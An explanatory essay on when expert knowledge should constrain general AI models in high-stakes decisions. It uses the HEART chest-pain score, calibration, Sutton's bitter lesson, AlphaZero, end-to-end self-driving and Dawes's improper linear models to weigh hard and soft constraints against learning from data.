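# When expert knowledge should constrain general AI models in high-stakes decisions

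## What it means to constrain a model with expert knowledge

Expert structure is knowledge from a field that people have fixed into a decision system through its variables, equations, rules, thresholds or division into modules. Hospitals, courts, weather services and carmakers have built up a great deal of it over decades. A general model, such as a large language model, starts with few assumptions about the field and learns from examples. General models can now often do without expert structure, so designers of high-stakes systems have to choose whether to build that knowledge into the model, use it as a check outside the model, or leave the model to learn what it needs.

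Emergency doctors routinely decide whether a patient with chest pain can go home, and this decision illustrates the options. *Scoring systems for the triage and assessment of short-term cardiovascular risk* (Ashburn, O'Neill and colleagues, 2021) reports 8 to 10 million such visits a year in the United States. Fewer than one in ten of these patients has an acute coronary syndrome, a sudden shortage of blood to the heart muscle that includes heart attacks. Sending home a patient who has the syndrome can be fatal, but keeping all the others crowds wards and leads to invasive tests that carry their own risks.

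### The HEART score and a general model

Dutch doctors devised the HEART score in the 2000s for this decision. The score is named for its five items: history (the patient's account of the pain), electrocardiogram (ECG), age, risk factors such as smoking and diabetes, and troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood. The doctor gives each item 0, 1 or 2 points and adds up the points.

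| Item | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | Slightly suspicious | Moderately suspicious | Highly suspicious |
| ECG | Normal | Non-specific change | Marked ST depression, a sign of poor blood supply |
| Age | Under 45 | 45 to 64 | 65 or over |
| Risk factors | None | One or two | Three or more, or known arterial disease |
| Troponin | Within the normal limit | One to three times the limit | At least three times the limit |

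On the HEART score for chest pain, a 58-year-old smoker with a moderately suspicious history and a normal ECG and troponin scores 3. Totals of 0 to 3 count as low risk, and the patient can usually leave. *A prospective validation of the HEART score for chest pain patients* (Backus, Six and colleagues, 2013) reports that the score "was not developed from a database". Its designers drew on clinical experience and the medical literature, and wanted a score that doctors could calculate without a computer.

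A general model could instead take in the whole record, including every note, old test results and the patient's own words. *Large language models for acute coronary syndrome triage at first medical contact* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a step towards this, a language model that receives only the patient's narrative, medical history and vital signs, with no ECG or troponin. On 16,428 past cases, it distinguished patients with the syndrome from those without it better than a panel of 20 cardiologists who had the same information, and better than a ChatGPT model that is now long out of date. The model was not purely general, because the team had trained it further on records from the four hospitals where they then tested it, but nobody told it to count risk factors or apply a cutoff at 65.

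### How to measure such a rule

Backus and colleagues followed 2,388 patients from ten Dutch hospitals. Within six weeks, 407 of them had a major cardiac event, defined as a heart attack, a procedure to open or bypass a coronary artery, the discovery of a narrowing that would normally require such a procedure, or death. A rule's sensitivity is the share of these 407 patients whom it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of the other 1,981 whom it flags. Both depend on the cutoff the doctor chooses.

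| Whom the hospital keeps | Events caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 407 (100%) | 1,981 (100%) |
| Scores of 4 and above | 392 (96%) | 1,126 (57%) |
| Scores of 7 and above | 209 (51%) | 208 (10%) |

Accuracy, the share of correct calls, is a poor measure here because a rule that sent every patient home would have been right 83% of the time.

The area under the curve (AUC) summarises performance over all possible cut-offs. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen patient who had an event scored higher than a randomly chosen patient who did not, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. HEART reached 0.83 in the Dutch study. The language model's AUC was 0.935, against 0.890 for the cardiologists. Those two figures are not comparable with HEART's because the patients differed and the model predicted a diagnosis, not later events.

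AUC measures only ranking. Calibration measures how closely stated probabilities match how often events happen. In a well-calibrated model, about 2 in 100 patients with a stated risk of 2% have an event. Halving every stated probability would leave the AUC unchanged but ruin the calibration. Calibration is also easy to lose under distribution shift, when the cases a model is used on differ from those it was built on. In the Dutch emergency departments, 1.7% of patients with scores of 0 to 3 had an event. *Performance of the HEART Score in pre-hospital settings* reports 4.7% when ambulance or other staff calculated the score before the patient reached hospital, though that figure rests on four patients. It is above the 2% that doctors often treat as the limit for early discharge. *Hospital Admission Despite Low-Risk History, Electrocardiogram, Age, Risk factors, and Troponin (HEART)* (Wang,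 Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.36% among 33,392 low scorers in six American emergency departments. The three studies used different definitions of an event and different troponin tests, which explains some of the gap, but a doctor who reads "low risk" off the card would not know which of these numbers applies.

### Five places where expert knowledge can enter

*Informed Machine Learning* (2019), a survey of ways to combine knowledge with data, divides the learning process into four parts: the training data, the set of models the learner can choose from, the learning algorithm and the final model. *Explainable Machine Learning with Prior Knowledge* (2021) describes how knowledge can enter at each of them. For the chest-pain decision, these parts correspond roughly to the inputs, the form of the model, its parameters and its output. Knowledge can also enter from outside the model, through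 the person who may overrule it.

**Inputs.** HEART's designers picked five items out of the hundreds in a patient's record. In the Dutch data, adding the other items to troponin improved prediction, raising the AUC from 0.70 for troponin alone to 0.78 with the ECG and 0.83 with all five items. Laboratories have since adopted far more sensitive troponin tests. *The HEART score has less utility with high sensitivity troponin* (Harris, Heier and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUC of 0.883 for ECG and troponin alone, against 0.876 for the full score, in 1,014 patients at a Kentucky hospital. Only 46 of those patients had the outcome, and most of them counted because of a diagnosis at the visit itself, which relies on troponin. Even so, the result suggests that history, age and risk factors were useful partly because the older troponin tests were less sensitive.

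Expert knowledge can constrain a model's form. HEART, for example, is a sum, so each item adds the same amount regardless of the others. If a slightly odd ECG means more in a young patient than in an old one, a sum cannot represent that. A large network can, but it needs enough cases to learn such combinations. HEART's additive form also means that a patient with troponin at three times the limit and no other points scores 2, which is low risk. Ashburn and colleagues call discharging such patients untenable. Splitting a system into separate modules, as some makers of self-driving cars do, is also a decision about form.

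**Parameters.** HEART's designers also set the weights, and gave every item the same maximum. Backus, Six and colleagues (2016), in *Prognostic factors in chest pain patients*, later fitted the weights to the 2,388 Dutch patients. The AUC rose from 0.83 to 0.85, a small reward for replacing the doctors' guesses. A designer need not choose between the two sets of weights. One can look for the weights w that minimise

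L(w) + λ Σ (wⱼ − eⱼ)²

where L(w) is the total misfit to past patients, eⱼ is the expert's weight for item j, and λ sets how much it costs to depart from the expert. With λ at zero the data decide alone; with a very large λ the expert's weights stand. At any fixed λ, the misfit term grows as patients accumulate while the penalty does not, so the data win in the end if they disagree with the expert. Statisticians call such a starting assumption a prior.

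The cut-off at 4 is the simplest example of constraining a model's output. The HEART Pathway, a later American version, adds more conditions. To count as low risk, a patient must have normal troponin both on arrival and three hours later, 0 to 3 points on the other four items, no known coronary disease, and no ECG signs of poor blood supply. In a study of 8,474 American patients cited by Ashburn and colleagues, 31% met these conditions, and 0.5% of those had an event within 30 days. A co-author of the Ashburn review designed the Pathway. A hospital could keep the same conditions and replace the points with a language model's estimate. The conditions would then be an action check, a separate component that tests the model's output before anyone acts on it.

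The downside of adding a check depends on the procedure it is added to. In *High-Sensitivity Cardiac Troponin I and Clinical Risk Scores*, Chapman, Hesse and colleagues (2018) added the requirement of a low HEART score to two troponin-based procedures for ruling out heart attacks. The weaker procedure had missed 27 events. With the extra requirement it missed one, and about 33 more patients stayed in hospital for each event caught. The stronger procedure had missed only three events, and the same requirement cut the share of patients who could leave from 65% to 24%. That meant at least 260 extra stays for each event it could have caught.

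A doctor can still override the score and admit a patient whom it would send home. In the American departments that Wang, Chou and colleagues studied, doctors admitted 6.3% of low scorers. Of these patients, 1.90% had an event within 30 days, compared with 0.26% of those who went home. The doctors evidently picked out patients who differed from the rest. But most of the events were stents and bypasses, which admission itself makes more likely, and heart attacks were about equally rare in both groups. Overrides can also cancel a rule's benefit. Poldervaart, Reitsma and colleagues (2017), in *Effect of Using the HEART Score in Patients With Chest Pain*, introduced the score at nine Dutch hospitals in random order. It proved safe, but early discharges did not rise significantly, possibly because doctors hesitated to send low scorers home.

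### Hard and soft constraints

A hard constraint is a limit that the system cannot break, regardless of the data. The Pathway's troponin condition is a hard constraint because a patient with raised troponin cannot be classed as low risk, however reassuring their history. A soft constraint is a starting assumption that enough data can outweigh, like the prior on the weights above.

Any of the five places can hold either kind, and designers sometimes impose a hard constraint without noticing. Leaving out a variable is a completely hard constraint, because no amount of data will bring it back. HEART's weights are also hard, because data from ten thousand new patients would not change them. Yet the original score gives raised troponin at most two points, so a young patient with a harmless-sounding history can have raised troponin and still get a low total. The score has no limit to prevent this,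 but doctors seem to have supplied one themselves, since they admitted 19 of the 21 patients in the American study who had the maximum troponin points and a low total.

A hard constraint is also only as reliable as the measurement it uses. Hospitals in the Dutch study used different troponin tests with different normal limits, so a patient with a slightly raised level could be above the limit at one hospital and below it at another.

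### Who combines the evidence, and what the formula is made of

Debates about expert knowledge often confuse whether a person or a formula should combine the evidence with whether the formula should come from expert knowledge or from data alone. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) uses a distinction that the psychologist Paul Meehl drew in 1954. A mechanical rule is any step-by-step procedure that turns data into a decision, and an actuarial rule is a mechanical rule based on the rates of past outcomes. The original HEART is mechanical but not actuarial, while the refitted version, which uses the same five items, is both.

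Formulas have a strong record against unaided experts, going back to parole studies of the 1920s, and chest pain fits the pattern. Ashburn and colleagues cite an 18-site study in which doctors' overall impression had a sensitivity of 88%, and a pooled analysis of 44,202 patients in which the HEART score had a sensitivity of 96%. The comparison is loose because the patients were different. If it holds, it favours using a formula to add up the evidence, but it leaves open where the formula should come from, since HEART consists entirely of doctors' knowledge. The old studies don't prove that expert knowledge is dispensable either.

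The language model and the cardiologists it beat had the same information, so the comparison is a fair test of which combines it better. But it did not test the model against a formula that experts had written for the same information, so it doesn't show whether a hospital should drop expert structure. That question requires comparisons like the refitting of HEART, which remove the person and change only where the weights come from.

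### Why the stakes matter

In a high-stakes decision, errors do serious harm, and some kinds usually do more than others. The harm ratio is how many times worse a missed case is than a false alarm. In the Dutch data, lowering the cut-off from 7 to 4 catches 183 more events and adds 918 false alarms, about five for each event. Keeping everyone would catch the last 15 events, with 57 more false alarms for each. Of these three policies (a cut-off of 7, a cut-off of 4, and keeping everyone), a cut-off of 4 is best if a missed event is between 5 and 57 times as bad as a needless stay. Ashburn and colleagues report that most emergency doctors want a miss rate below 1%, which implies a ratio of about 99 or more. By that standard, even HEART's low-risk group is not safe enough to send home. Training a model for accuracy alone sets the ratio to one, whether or not anyone chose it.

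Such decisions also offer few chances to learn from mistakes. A typical American emergency doctor sees about 175 patients with chest pain a year. At the Dutch rates, about 64 of them would score 0 to 3, and one of those would have an event. The patient would quite possibly be treated at another hospital, so the doctor who discharged them would never hear of it.

The cases that matter most are rare or unusual. Fewer than 30% of patients with an acute coronary syndrome report the textbook symptoms, and up to a quarter have a normal ECG. A good average can hide weaker performance in the very group that needs care. HEART's AUC was 0.86 in patients aged 75 and under, but 0.73 in older patients.

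People disagree about what to do with expert knowledge. Some would let general models learn freely because they expect hand-built structure to hold a model back once it has enough data. Others would build tested knowledge into the model because they think data will always be scarce where errors do the most harm. A third proposal leaves the model itself unconstrained but checks each action against fixed limits before the model takes it. Defenders of expert discretion want a person to keep the power to depart from any formula or model, because some patients will not fit it.

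## The case for letting general models learn without expert constraints

People who want general models to learn freely usually start from the history of AI research. The best-known account is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) by Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta who helped found reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. According to Sutton, researchers have repeatedly built their own knowledge of a field into their programs. He writes that this always helped at first, but progress then levelled off, and a method that relied on large amounts of computation eventually overtook those programs.

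Sutton attributes the success of general methods to the falling price of computation. Most researchers work as if the amount of computation were fixed, in which case adding human knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a program. But over a period a little longer than a typical research project, far more computation becomes available. The two kinds of method that can use it are search, which looks ahead through possible moves, and learning. Sutton accepts that researchers could combine these methods with built-in knowledge. In practice, he thinks, the two approaches compete for researchers' time, and built-in knowledge complicates programs in ways that make them harder to scale up.

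Sutton draws his examples from chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In a speech competition of the 1970s, statistical models beat programs that contained knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. In vision, programs that looked for edges gave way to neural networks that learn their own features. Those networks still use convolution, which applies the same small filter across the whole image and so builds in the assumption that an object looks the same wherever it appears. Sutton mentions this himself, so his history shows researchers reducing built-in knowledge to a few very general assumptions.

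His chess example also depends partly on expert knowledge. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, won by massive search. But Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) point out in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* that programs of this type judged positions by features that grandmasters had handcrafted. Search beat programs with more built-in chess knowledge, but a champion program with almost none didn't appear until twenty years later.

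### From AlphaGo to AlphaZero

The strongest evidence for Sutton's view comes from a series of programs from which the AI company DeepMind removed human knowledge in stages between 2015 and 2017. Go was a natural place to start because, according to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), no scientist had found successful heuristics for the game.

AlphaGo's developers first trained a neural network to predict human experts' moves, then improved it through games against itself. The program beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015 and Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles, in 2016. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started from random moves, with only the rules of the game. Its network suggested promising moves and estimated who would win, and a search used both to look ahead. The search usually found better moves than the network alone, so training adjusted the network to match the search's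 choices and the games' final results. The improved network then guided the next round of search.

AlphaZero applied a more general version of the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go. In each match below, the program with less human knowledge is named first.

| Match | Human knowledge in the opponent | Result over 100 games |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero v AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat Lee Sedol | Expert games and handcrafted features | 100–0 |
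| AlphaGo Zero, larger version, v AlphaGo Master | Expert games and handcrafted features | 89–11 |
| AlphaZero v Stockfish (chess) | Handcrafted evaluation and search rules | 28 wins, 72 draws |
| AlphaZero v Elmo (shogi) | Handcrafted search rules | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses |
| AlphaZero v AlphaGo Zero after three days' training | Use of the symmetry of the Go board | 60–40 |

The 100–0 result exaggerates the effect of dropping human games, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* reports that two changes in network design each added about 600 points on the Elo scale, on which a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. A fairer comparison in the same paper showed that human games helped at first but then limited how well the network played. The researchers trained a network of the same design to predict experts' moves. It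 initially played better than the self-taught one and remained better at predicting what a professional would do, but within 24 hours the self-taught player was beating it.

In chess, AlphaZero replaced decades of work on piece values, pawn structure and king safety. It passed Stockfish's level after four hours of training and examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. These matches are now nine years old and matter as history, since hospitals and carmakers face different choices. They also show how long expert structure can stay useful, since handcrafted programs had played above human level for two decades before a general method overtook them.

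### Why built-in knowledge can hold a system back

Expert knowledge is usually at least roughly right, but one reason it can still do harm is that more data cannot repair a false assumption. More cases reduce the error that comes from having seen too few, but not the error that comes from a wrong assumption. With ten million patients, statisticians could find the best weights for the HEART score very precisely, but the score would still be a sum, and it would still misjudge young patients if an abnormal ECG means more for them. Similarly, the Go network that imitated experts rested on the assumption that the best move is the one an expert would play, so more expert games could only have made it a better imitator. When there are few cases, though, a slightly false assumption can do less damage than having none, which is the main argument for building expert knowledge in.

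Dividing a system into stages can also lose information. In a traditional self-driving system, one module detects objects, another predicts where they will go and a third plans the car's path. Each module passes on only what its programmers chose to include. *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, an article in the newsletter Understanding AI, gives the example of a record that holds a vehicle's type, its speed and whether its turn signal is on.

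Suppose the record for a pedestrian holds only type, position and speed, and a car encounters 100 people standing at the kerb. Ten are leaning forward and looking for a gap in the traffic, and eight of them step out. Two of the other 90 also step out. The cameras capture the difference in posture, but the record is the same for all 100 people: pedestrian, at the kerb, speed zero. Suppose also that failing to slow for someone who steps out is 20 times as bad as slowing needlessly.

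| What the car does | Steps out, car has not slowed | Needless slowing | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never slows | 10 | 0 | 200 |
| Always slows | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| Slows for people leaning forward | 2 | 2 | 42 |

The planning module cannot follow the best of these policies, because it would have to give different answers to identical records. Training it on more data would not help. Information theorists call the general result the data processing inequality. If a stage computes Z from X alone, Z cannot carry more information about an outcome Y than X did:

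I(Y; Z) ≤ I(Y; X)

How much the loss matters depends on the stakes. In this example, the car should slow for everyone once the harm ratio exceeds 44, so knowing people's posture would not change the decision.

Programmers could add a field for posture, but they would first have to think of it, and then of each other missing field. Dmitri Dolgov, co-chief executive of the robotaxi company Waymo, told Understanding AI that one cannot list a sufficient set of variables for driving. Waymo still uses modules, but they learn what to pass to one another. During training, errors in the final driving decision lead to corrections in every module, so the modules would learn to pass on information about posture if it improved the driving. The argument from lost information is therefore much weaker against modules in general than against hand-written interfaces.

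Hand-written rules can also conflict with each other. Twenty rules form 190 pairs, and 200 rules form 19,900. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, gave an example in a 2025 post quoted in *A Debate About the Soul of Autonomous Driving*. A car must either drive through a large puddle or enter the oncoming lane, which is usually dangerous, but here the driver can see far enough ahead to know that nobody is coming. A programmer would need an exception to the lane rule that depends on the puddle's size and the view ahead, then probably others for cyclists, bends and rain. Each exception can break a rule that worked before. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes engineers spending years on heuristics for rare situations that human drivers handle intuitively.

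### Why Tesla and Wayve rejected hand-built modules

Tesla once used the modular approach. Elluswamy said the company liked it because it was much easier to debug, but that "codifying human values was really difficult". In 2024 Tesla released version 12 of its driving software, which, according to Nebot and Berrio Perez, replaced thousands of lines of hand-written code with a single neural network. In his post, Elluswamy also calls the interfaces between perception, prediction and planning ill-defined, and says end-to-end learning is consistent with the bitter lesson.

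Wayve, a British company that develops self-driving software, set out from the start to replace hand-built driving systems with one learned model. Its chief executive, Alex Kendall, has said that the company's first pitch to investors in 2017 discussed the standard practice of splitting driving into components and engineering most of them by hand. On a podcast from the chip designer Arm, he recalled how "brittle and frustrating" it had been to build robots from hand-written code. Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0* reports that Wayve's system can adapt to new cities and vehicles within weeks.

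These positions come from companies that sell the approach. Tesla's decision to delete its code is good evidence that its engineers found the code hard to extend, but it doesn't show that the rules had made the cars less safe. Dolgov disagrees with the approach, calling a single undivided model easy to start with but "wildly inadequate" for full autonomy at scale. His company also has a product to defend, so safety records are a better guide than either side's account of its design. The two sides' designs may also differ less than the companies suggest. Understanding AI noted that Wayve's own diagram of its system includes a "safety expert sub-system", about which the company has published little.

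Tesla's appeal to the bitter lesson also fits poorly with how such systems learn. Elluswamy says that training on human data teaches the cars human values. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe the usual procedure as imitating good human drivers, then using reinforcement learning on rare and dangerous cases. This procedure is much closer to AlphaGo, which began with expert games, than to AlphaGo Zero.

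### Language models and absorbed expert knowledge

A language model learns a good deal of expert knowledge even though it has no hand-written medical rules. In a first phase called pretraining, developers train it to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of writing, which includes textbooks, clinical guidelines and papers on scores such as HEART. To predict the text of a cardiology guideline well, the model has to learn much of what the guideline recommends.

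This absorbed knowledge works as a soft constraint. Like the expert weights eⱼ in the formula for refitting HEART, it gives the model a starting point that later training on patient records can shift. But nobody chooses λ, the strength of the pull towards that starting point, and there is no list of weights to inspect. The model may have absorbed outdated guidelines along with current ones. Most models also stop learning once they are in use, so new outcomes change them only when developers retrain them. Even without retraining, an unusual patient history can lead a language model away from the textbook answer, whereas a fixed cut-off doesn't allow such exceptions.

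Both sides expect the model to have expert knowledge, so much of the dispute is about whether that knowledge should be a fixed constraint. A hospital that constrains a language model with the HEART Pathway's troponin condition adds little knowledge that the model lacks, but it guarantees that the model cannot set the condition aside.

Sutton is unhappy with language models for this reason. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, published as *Richard Sutton*, he said that they use massive computation, as his essay recommends, but are "also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would be another instance of the bitter lesson. Patel suggested instead that imitating human text gives a model a reasonable first guess at many problems, and that later learning from experience can build on it. Sutton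 replied that starting from human knowledge does not have to be bad, but that in practice it always has been, perhaps because people become locked into it.

He also objected to calling pretraining a prior. A prior is an initial belief about some truth, he argued, and a language model cannot learn from ordinary conversation what the right thing to say was. He did not object to human advice in reinforcement learning, where rewards show whether the advice was good. By that standard, much medical knowledge is acceptable as a starting assumption, because doctors can check facts such as whether a patient with chest pain has a heart attack within six weeks.

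Sutton's preferred system would have even less built in. In an MIT lecture reported in The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026), he described an agent that "contains nothing specific to the world" and learns while in use. He acknowledged that he could not yet show a large-scale example because methods for continual learning are not reliable enough. He said we would have to see whether something else would supersede language models.

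The view that general models should learn without expert constraints has two versions. Sutton wants systems to learn from experience with as little human knowledge as possible. Most people who build driving systems and medical models want them to learn from human records and text, without anyone fixing rules in advance. The Go results support Sutton's version, since even expert examples became a handicap in that game. For high-stakes decisions, though, only the version that uses human records is available today.

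### What games have that hospitals lack

DeepMind could train its Go models on unlimited games with exact rules, and their mistakes harmed no one. The larger version of AlphaGo Zero played 29 million games against itself in 40 days, each with a definite result. American emergency departments get about that many chest-pain visits in three years, while the Dutch HEART study of chest pain recorded 407 events that a model could learn from.

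A Go program can also try a move that any expert would reject and see what happens, but doctors cannot send home patients with raised troponin to find out how many have heart attacks. In the American study of low HEART scores, doctors discharged only two patients with maximum troponin points, which leaves a learning system almost no data to learn from. Records made by careful experts contain the fewest examples of the mistakes that a new system most needs to avoid.

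Self-taught systems don't necessarily learn the basics first. Ladders, long capturing sequences that can run across the whole board, are among the first things human beginners learn in Go, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only much later in its training. In Go, this meant losing some practice games. A medical system that excelled at difficult cases but had not yet learned to recognize a basic danger would be unsafe to use.

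Sutton himself makes a related distinction. When Patel pointed to language models' success at olympiad mathematics, Sutton answered that mathematics is closer to planning with known rules, while the consequences of actions in the physical world have to be learned.

### Simulation, fleet data and transfer

Supporters of free learning reply that engineers can simulate failures that are too dangerous or too rare to learn from in reality. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe simulations of cars cutting in abruptly, odd road works and unpredictable pedestrians, which would be slow or unsafe to collect data on from real roads. Tesla tests new models in a simulator that is itself a neural network. But unlike a simulated game of Go, which is the same as a real one, a simulated street is only as good as its model of how people behave. Nebot and Berrio Perez say that the realism of simulations and the design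 of rewards limit how well improvements carry over to real driving.

Sutton is harsher. The Next Web's *A Turing Award winner says the industry's fix for running out of data…* (2026) reports his view that the world is infinitely complex and any simulation of it is "microscopic". The article adds that somebody has to decide which artificial data to generate, which brings back human judgement, an objection that follows from his essay.

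Another reply is to collect real experience on a huge scale. Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* reports Elluswamy's figure of 500 years of driving from Tesla's fleet every day. At that rate, a situation that one car would meet once in a thousand years turns up every other day. This is a serious answer for driving, where rare events are the main difficulty. However, the recordings mostly show what human drivers did, and people react inconsistently in emergencies. Medicine has no comparable stock of rare cases, and only about 120 of the low scorers in the large American HEART study had an event.

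The third reply is transfer, where a model applies what it learned elsewhere to a field with few examples. Waymo's system includes a model trained using Gemini, Google's general AI model, and the company says Gemini's broad knowledge of the world helps with rare and novel scenes. For example, a general model has learned a great deal about police officers and crashes, which may help even if the driving data never shows an officer directing traffic around a crash. Transfer seems the most promising reply for medicine, where good examples are scarce and written knowledge is plentiful. It is also the reply Sutton likes least, because it imports human knowledge.

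He concedes in his essay that built-in knowledge always helps in the short term, and he told Patel that the bitter lesson is an observation about one 70-year period and need not hold for the next. In Go, the advantage of human examples lasted less than a day of training. For chest pain, the advantage lasts until enough patients have gone through the emergency department and had their outcomes recorded, and faster computers do little to shorten that wait.

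## The case for building tested knowledge into the model

People who want to build expert knowledge into models usually accept that enough data would outweigh it, but they doubt that high-stakes decisions will supply that much. The amount needed depends on how wrong the experts are, and the trade-off is easy to calculate for a single risk estimate.

### When an expert's figure beats the data

Suppose a hospital wants to know the risk of a heart attack among one kind of patient. It can count how many of its last n patients of that kind had one, or it can ask a cardiologist. The count is right on average but varies by chance, with an expected squared error of s²/n, where s² is the variance of a single case. The cardiologist's figure is off by some fixed amount b, so its squared error is b² however many patients the hospital has seen. The cardiologist's figure is therefore more accurate as long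 as

n < s²/b²

For a yes-or-no outcome with a true risk of p, s² is p(1 − p), which is 0.0475 if the true risk is 5%. If a cardiologist estimates 4%, the error is 0.01, so b² is 0.0001 and the hospital needs 475 patients before its own count is as accurate. If the cardiologist estimates 2%, the error is three times as large, so b² is 0.0009 and the hospital needs about 53 patients, a ninth as many.

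The hospital can also use both. It can treat the cardiologist's figure e as if it were the event rate among m extra patients, and estimate the risk as

(n × observed rate + m × e) / (n + m)

This is a soft constraint, and m has the same role as λ in the formula for refitting HEART. The best choice of m is s²/b², the number of patients whose data would be as accurate as the expert's figure. The expected squared error is then s²/(n + m), which is smaller than both s²/n and b². For the cardiologist who says 4%, the typical errors (the square root of the expected squared error) are as follows, in percentage points:

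| Patients seen | Count alone | Expert alone | Both, with m = 475 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.2 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 475 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| 2,000 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.4 |

Nobody can know b exactly without knowing the true risk, but a rough estimate is enough, because any m between half and twice s²/b² gives a smaller expected error than either source alone, at every sample size. The bigger danger is trusting an expert too much. If the hospital gives the cardiologist's estimate of 2% a weight of 475 patients, then after 475 real patients the combined estimate has a typical error of 1.6 points, compared with 1.0 for the count alone. That error shrinks as patients accumulate, whereas a hard constraint at 2% would leave it at 3 points permanently. The best guide to b is how close the expert's past estimates came to what happened, so the case for using expert knowledge is stronger when that knowledge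 has been tested.

Even large datasets often contain few cases of the outcome that matters. Suppose an expert estimates a 5% risk at 4%, an error of one fifth. The rate observed in a dataset becomes about as accurate as the expert's estimate at 475 patients, of whom about 24 have the event. If the true risk is 0.1% and the expert is again off by a fifth, this takes 24,975 patients, of whom about 25 have the event. When the outcome is rare, such an expert's estimate is therefore about as accurate as data with 25 events, however many patients are needed to observe them.

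The American study of low HEART scores had 33,392 patients, but only about 120 of them had an event. If a hospital divided them into 20 groups by age, sex and history, each group would average about six events. An expert whose estimates were off by 40% in every group would be about as accurate as estimates from the data.

Flexible models can need far more data than simpler ones such as logistic regression, which adds up weighted variables and converts the total into a probability. *Beyond Comparing Machine Learning and Logistic Regression in Clinical Prediction Modelling* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which a random forest, an average of many decision trees, could need more than 20 times as many events per variable as logistic regression. Even logistic regression often lacks data. In a 2023 review cited in the same paper, 73% of clinical models that used it had fewer patients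 than the recommended minimum.

### Improper linear models

Robyn Dawes, a psychologist at the University of Oregon, showed that little of a useful formula has to come from data. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), he calls a weighted sum "proper" if its weights are fitted to predict past outcomes as well as possible. In an improper model, the weights come from somewhere else, such as intuition, chance or a decision to make them all equal. Experts choose the variables and say whether each one raises or lowers the prediction. The variables are then put on a common scale so that a test score of 700 doesn't swamp a grade average of 3.5.

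With Corrigan, in 1974, Dawes had compared several ways of setting the weights. The figures below are correlations between predictions and outcomes.

| Outcome | Data | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights on new cases | Best weights in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 861 patients, 11 variables | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades at Illinois | 90 students, 10 variables | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
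| Later faculty ratings at Oregon | 111 students, 3 variables | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Values of ellipses | 3 variables | 0.84 | 0.97 | not reported | 0.97 |

Dawes lists five studies, but two of them concern the same Illinois students. He and Corrigan built models by fixing only the direction of each variable's weight and drawing its size at random, 10,000 times for each example. Even these models did at least as well as the average human judge.

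The experimenters calculated each ellipse's value by multiplying its size, eccentricity and greyness in pairs and adding the products. A plain sum of the three variables has the wrong form because it leaves out the products, but it still correlated 0.97 with the true values. A sum can therefore be a good approximation even when the variables interact, provided that increasing any one of them always raises the value.

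Dawes reports that fitted weights need 15 or 20 cases per variable before they beat equal weights on new data, and the results for the fitted weights agree with this. Fitted weights clearly did better in the psychiatric study, which had 78 patients per variable. Equal weights did slightly better at Illinois, which had only nine students per variable. They also did better at Oregon, where the researchers fitted the weights on half the students, or about 18 per variable.

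Two ways of weighting the same variables often give similar rankings. Suppose one doctor scores patients by X + 2Y and another by 2X + Y, where X and Y are on the same scale and have correlation r. The correlation between the two scores is

(4 + 5r) / (5 + 4r)

The correlation between the scores is 0.80 when r is zero and 0.93 when r is 0.5. If X and Y tend to rise together, as age and the number of risk factors do, a patient who is high on one is usually high on the other, so which one counts double matters little. When r is −0.5, the correlation between the scores falls to 0.50, and the choice of weights matters a good deal. Getting a direction wrong is worse, because X + Y and X − Y are uncorrelated.

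Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, tried to put a limit on the loss from using equal weights. For k uncorrelated variables whose true weights lie anywhere between 0.25 and 0.75, he calculated that replacing every weight with 0.5 would lose an expected k/96 of the variance in the outcome. His integral omits a factor of two, so the correct loss is k/48, or about 6% for three variables. That is still modest, and chance patterns and outliers in the data cannot distort equal weights.

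Wainer concluded that prediction very rarely requires unequal weights, even when the true ones are known. The predictions about the psychiatric patients are a counterexample. Fitted weights explained 21% of the variance (the squared correlation) and equal weights 12%, so a hospital that insisted on equal weights would have lost nearly half of the explained variance.

Correlation also measures something closer to ranking than to calibration. Dawes defended it on the grounds that most social choices involve picking the best from a set of candidates. That is true of university admissions, but an emergency doctor has to know whether one patient's risk is below 2%. A hospital using equal weights needs past outcomes to turn the total into a probability, but it only has to fit an intercept and a slope instead of a weight for every variable.

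HEART is close to an improper linear model, and refitting its weights to the Dutch patients improved it only slightly, as Dawes would have expected. He and Corrigan concluded that good prediction depends on choosing the right variables and adding them up.

Much of the expert's contribution lies in identifying and rating the features that a formula then combines. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993), in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, describe pathologists who rated biopsies from patients with Hodgkin's disease on nine features. The pathologists' overall ratings of severity barely predicted survival, but a formula that combined their nine ratings had modest success. The formula still depended on the pathologists to examine the slides and rate each feature.

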